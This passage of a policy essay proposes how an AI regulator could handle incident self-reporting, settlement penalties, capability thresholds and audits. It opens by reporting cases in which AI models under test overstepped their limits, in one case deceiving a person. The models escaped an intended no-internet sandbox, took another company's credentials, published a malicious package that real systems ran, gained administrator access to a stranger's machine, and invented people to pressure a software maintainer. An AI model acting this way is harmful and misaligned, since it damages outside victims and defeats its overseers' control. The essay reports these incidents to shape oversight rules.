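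OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three break-ins across six of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out*. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials and several hundred lines of data from a real company that happened to share a fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

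In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a stranger's machine (SC Media, *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*). In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation that the UK's AI Security Institute later investigated, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press its maintainer into accepting it (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The attack failed.

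The FAA's rules would exclude most of these reports. The agency does not apply its voluntary disclosure program to anyone whom regulations already require to report failures, and it ordinarily rejects a disclosure connected with an accident or incident. This makes sense in aviation, where investigators will learn of a crash anyway. An AI regulator that copied these rules would give no credit for the reports it most needs. It could instead require the reports by law, give no credit for filing them, and reduce the penalty for the lapse that a report reveals, such as a badly isolated test network.

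The FAA's time limit for reporting starts at detection, so under a similar rule an AI company that discovers in September what its model did in January could still report on time. This is fair to companies that search their logs, but lenient toward those that don't. Anthropic ran its big log search only after a competitor's accident. A better rule would require developers to search the logs of every risky test within, say, 30 days, and would start the reporting period at that deadline even if nobody had searched.

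The rules must also specify whose recklessness counts. Anthropic described its models as reckless, but a penalty should depend on what the company did. All four of Anthropic's own cases came from Irregular's tests with the same unintended internet access, which looks like one negligent mistake that the company found late. A repeat next year would be hard to call a mistake. The FAA handles repeats by comparing root causes, and it can refuse further disclosures about a recurring problem.

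One FAA exception is worth copying exactly. A company that volunteers for a joint audit can still get credit for a violation the audit uncovers, even though the agency already knows about it. Without that exception, a developer that let evaluators in would lose credit for the violations they found.

Companies stay quiet about violations when they get too little credit for disclosing them. After the FAA extended voluntary disclosure to drug and alcohol testing, an aviation lawyer doubted in Shackelford's *The FAA's New Part 120 Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* that the change would bring employers significant relief, and advised them to hire a lawyer to weigh the risk that the FAA would refuse the disclosure. If it did, the company's confession might become evidence against it. A regulator can reduce this worry by promising to decide within days whether to accept a disclosure, but it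 can't promise immunity from action by others. A lawyer quoted in SC Media's coverage of hacks thought that the victims could file criminal complaints.

If reporting an incident erased the whole penalty, a developer could run careless tests indefinitely, as long as it reported each incident, while strangers cleaned up their servers. Halving the penalty for a timely report seems a sensible limit, with no reduction for a repeat incident from the same cause and no effect on victims' right to sue. Amodei likewise argues in his outline that a company that follows the safety rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

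### When repairs replace money

The FAA lets repairs replace the whole fine, which works for a mistake that hurt nobody. When a developer is very rich, a good repair may also be worth more to the public than any likely fine. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and alignment, and moved dozens of engineers to safety work. The delay and transfers were voluntary, and Amodei said that no incident had caused them, but a regulator could accept a similar commitment in a settlement. Resident evaluators could easily check whether the training run had begun.

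As with railroads, the regulator should reduce a penalty only for verified work beyond the repair itself, such as isolating every test network the company uses. Otherwise, a company could lower its penalty by promising work it never does.

### A report ten days late

Suppose the developer with $40 billion in revenue learns on 3 March that a model under test has entered another company's server and copied its passwords. A contractor set up the network wrongly, and nobody at the developer checked it. The law requires a report within seven days, as does the bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The developer's lawyers want a complete account first, so it reports on 20 March, ten days after the deadline. (The bill is meant to prevent this delay by letting companies file a short initial report and add to it later.)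 The regulator had not heard of the incident before the report, and the other company has repaired the damage.

The calculation starts the same way with or without a floor:

1. The lapse was negligent, and outside systems were entered but repaired, so the matrix gives $20 million.
2. Ten days' lateness at $1 million a day adds $10 million, for a total of $30 million.
3. A timely report would have earned 50 percent off the lapse. The credit shrinks by 3 percentage points for each day late, so 20 percent remains, which is $4 million. The total falls to $26 million.

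From there the two versions differ. In the first, the regulator has no settlement floor and gives credit for promises. In the second, it has a 60 percent floor, takes 10 percent off for settling, and takes up to 30 percent off for repairs that its evaluators have verified.

| Step | No floor, unverified promises | Floor and verified repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Amount after self-reporting credit | $26.0 million | $26.0 million |
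| Lawyers put their chance of winning in court at 70 percent | −$7.8 million | No change, since they think they can prove the charges |
| Discount for settling | None | −$2.6 million |
| Developer offers to isolate all its test networks | −$9.1 million, half of what remains | −$7.8 million, if evaluators confirm it within six months |
| Settlement | $9.1 million | $15.6 million |
| Total if the repairs never happen | $9.1 million | $23.4 million |

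Under the second version, the developer might ask for another $5 million off because it has replaced its head of testing. The negotiators would have to refuse, since $15.6 million is already the minimum, 60 percent of $26 million. Under the first version, they could agree, and outsiders wouldn't know the reason.

The floor can push cases into court. If the developer thought the regulator had only a 40 percent chance of winning, and expected to spend $3 million on the case, it would expect to lose $13.4 million by fighting and would choose that over paying $15.6 million. An agency with an untested law would end up in court more often, which is a reason to let its head waive the floor while the law is unclear.

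The stricter version also makes a late confession less attractive. Suppose the developer had hidden the incident and the regulator found out months later. The matrix gives $100 million for a concealed lapse, and 100 days' lateness adds another $100 million. A developer that cared only about fines would come forward if reporting cost less than $200 million multiplied by the chance of being found out:

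| Choice | Cost of reporting | Reports if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| On time, floor and verified repairs | $6.0 million | 3.0% |
| Ten days late, no floor | $9.1 million | 4.6% |
| Ten days late, floor and verified repairs | $15.6 million | 7.8% |

If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the developer reports on time under the stricter rules, but once it is ten days late, it does better to keep quiet. Larger discounts for late reports would fix that but also reduce the penalty for being late. It seems better to raise the chance of discovery to 10 percent or so by protecting whistleblowers and giving resident evaluators the logs. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, which can make silence more tempting.

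### What triggers tougher measures

A written sequence of escalating responses is enough for ordinary violations. National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026) reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many American banks, announced such a policy in December 2026. It would generally offer an informal remedy before a formal one and pursue enforcement for repeats of violations it had already cited, so a bank can predict what comes next. An AI regulator should also follow the mine regulator's 2013 rule and count violations when it cites them, whether or not the company appeals.

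The drafter also needs a rule for stopping a model that might cause a catastrophe, because an enforcement ladder is too slow for that. The narrowest option is to act only when disaster is close. The FRONTIER Act provides emergency restrictions for imminent catastrophic risk. Even Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. In October, critics of a leaked draft bill from Anthropic said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI said the draft allowed the government to block models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic harm (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

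Amodei's November outline is much stronger. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety measures required at each, and could block the training or use of a model that crossed a threshold without them. He suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, for this role. The regulator would only have to show that a model has a certain capability and lacks a required safeguard, which is much easier than showing that a catastrophe is near.

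Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so a regulator deciding case by case may end up approving dangerous work. They have a point about thresholds that depend on a single test result. A cautious regulator could require the safeguards well before the tests show a dangerous capability, but the benefit would be limited if the tests are as poor as Westover and Sheffield think. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

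The outline also includes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Compliance would be easy to check, because an evaluator only has to confirm a date and which model did the work. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the wait is too short to stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The agency could lengthen the legal period, so it is more urgent to define "significantly more capable" before companies start arguing that each new model is only a small improvement.

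A regulator that can block the release of a model needs a rule for what happens when its review is late. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a framework under which developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would then bind developers only when the agency had enough staff to finish its reviews on time. If a review is late, developers should be free to release models below a set threshold but should have to wait by default for models above it. Those who have to wait should have access to a quick appeal.

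Some critics think all this mainly protects Anthropic. Hot Air argues that the evaluators come from a movement close to the company, and objects that sample legislation it circulated covered models trained with 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, and about 1 percent of what the article says today's leading models use. The objection to the threshold is fair, because a rule meant for five companies should not cover fifty, but raising the number would easily fix it. The complaint about motives matters less to a drafter, who can adopt a good rule whoever suggested it. Bullock proposes testing Anthropic's sincerity by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and publicly asking the company whether it supports the bill.

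### What to publish, and who audits

The FAA keeps voluntary disclosures confidential so that companies will be frank. An AI regulator has another reason for secrecy, because a full account of how a model broke into a server would also show others how to do it. But other companies learned a lot from OSHA's press releases, which named violators. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name would do little to hide its identity.

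The regulator could publish what happened, the damage, the penalty it first proposed and the reason for each reduction within a week of settling, and hold back the technical method until the affected companies have fixed the flaw. It should publish its criteria for blocking a model before it uses them. The advocacy group ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". Without published criteria, companies don't know what to comply with, and outsiders can't tell whether a model was blocked out of caution or favoritism.

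An AI regulator should require developers to file the safety rules their staff actually use. Zvi says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and has a separate policy of its own, and he fears companies could game required risk reports in the same way. An evaluator inside the company could compare the filed document with daily practice.

The FRONTIER Act would have GAO review the market for private verifiers every year, including its capacity, independence and barriers to entry. This guards against a shortage of inspectors and against inspectors becoming too close to the companies they inspect. GAO should also have access to the regulator's settlements, and because there will be so few, it can read every file instead of a sample.

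Sampling would also fail to show whether developers are hiding incidents. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, so an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one. Searching for every run in which a model contacted an address outside its test would work far better. The auditor could do this at each developer once a year and compare the results with the incidents the developer had reported. Any gap would give the regulator its first real estimate of the chance of discovery, which the system of self-reporting credit depends on.
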